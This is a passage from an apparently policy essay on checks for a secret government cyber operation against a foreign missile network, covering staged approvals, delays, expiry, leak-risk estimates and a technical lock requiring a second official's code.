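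| Stages | Watching may begin, but planting code and disabling missiles each need separate approval | From day 4 |
| Delay | Nobody plants code for two weeks after notice | Until day 18 |
| Expiry | All permissions end, and any planted code deletes itself | Day 90 |
| Sealed record | The government publishes a hash of the file, which opens after 20 years | From day 1 |

The law in the first row can be public because it names a type of act and reveals nothing about the flaw. Including the legislators and their advisers raises the number of people who know the secret from forty to fifty-six. If each person has a 400 in a million chance of leaking it per year, the chance of a leak during the 90 days rises from about 0.4 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

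The delay leaves 72 days to plant the code. During the first two weeks, the second official and the technical advisers can ask whether anyone has tested the method on a faithful copy of the network, how many missiles it might miss and what the other country's commanders would do if their screens went dark. If nobody has good answers, the government can keep watching. It would still learn whether an attack was coming, and if it withdrew, the other country's missiles would work as before.

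Suppose the network shows what may be preparations for a launch on day 30. The legislators can join a call within an hour, and the second official can look at the evidence at once. Congress could hardly vote in that time, so the government would have to rely on the exception for an attack that has begun. But preparations are not an attack, and they may be an exercise. A president who already wanted to disable the missiles would be tempted to read them as an attack, so the second official needs to see the original signals and not only a summary from the president's staff.

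If the second official's approval is only a written rule, a president might give the order without it, and whoever runs the program could still obey him. Engineers could instead build the program so that it will not start without a code from the second official, much as the locks on nuclear weapons stop a crew from using them alone.
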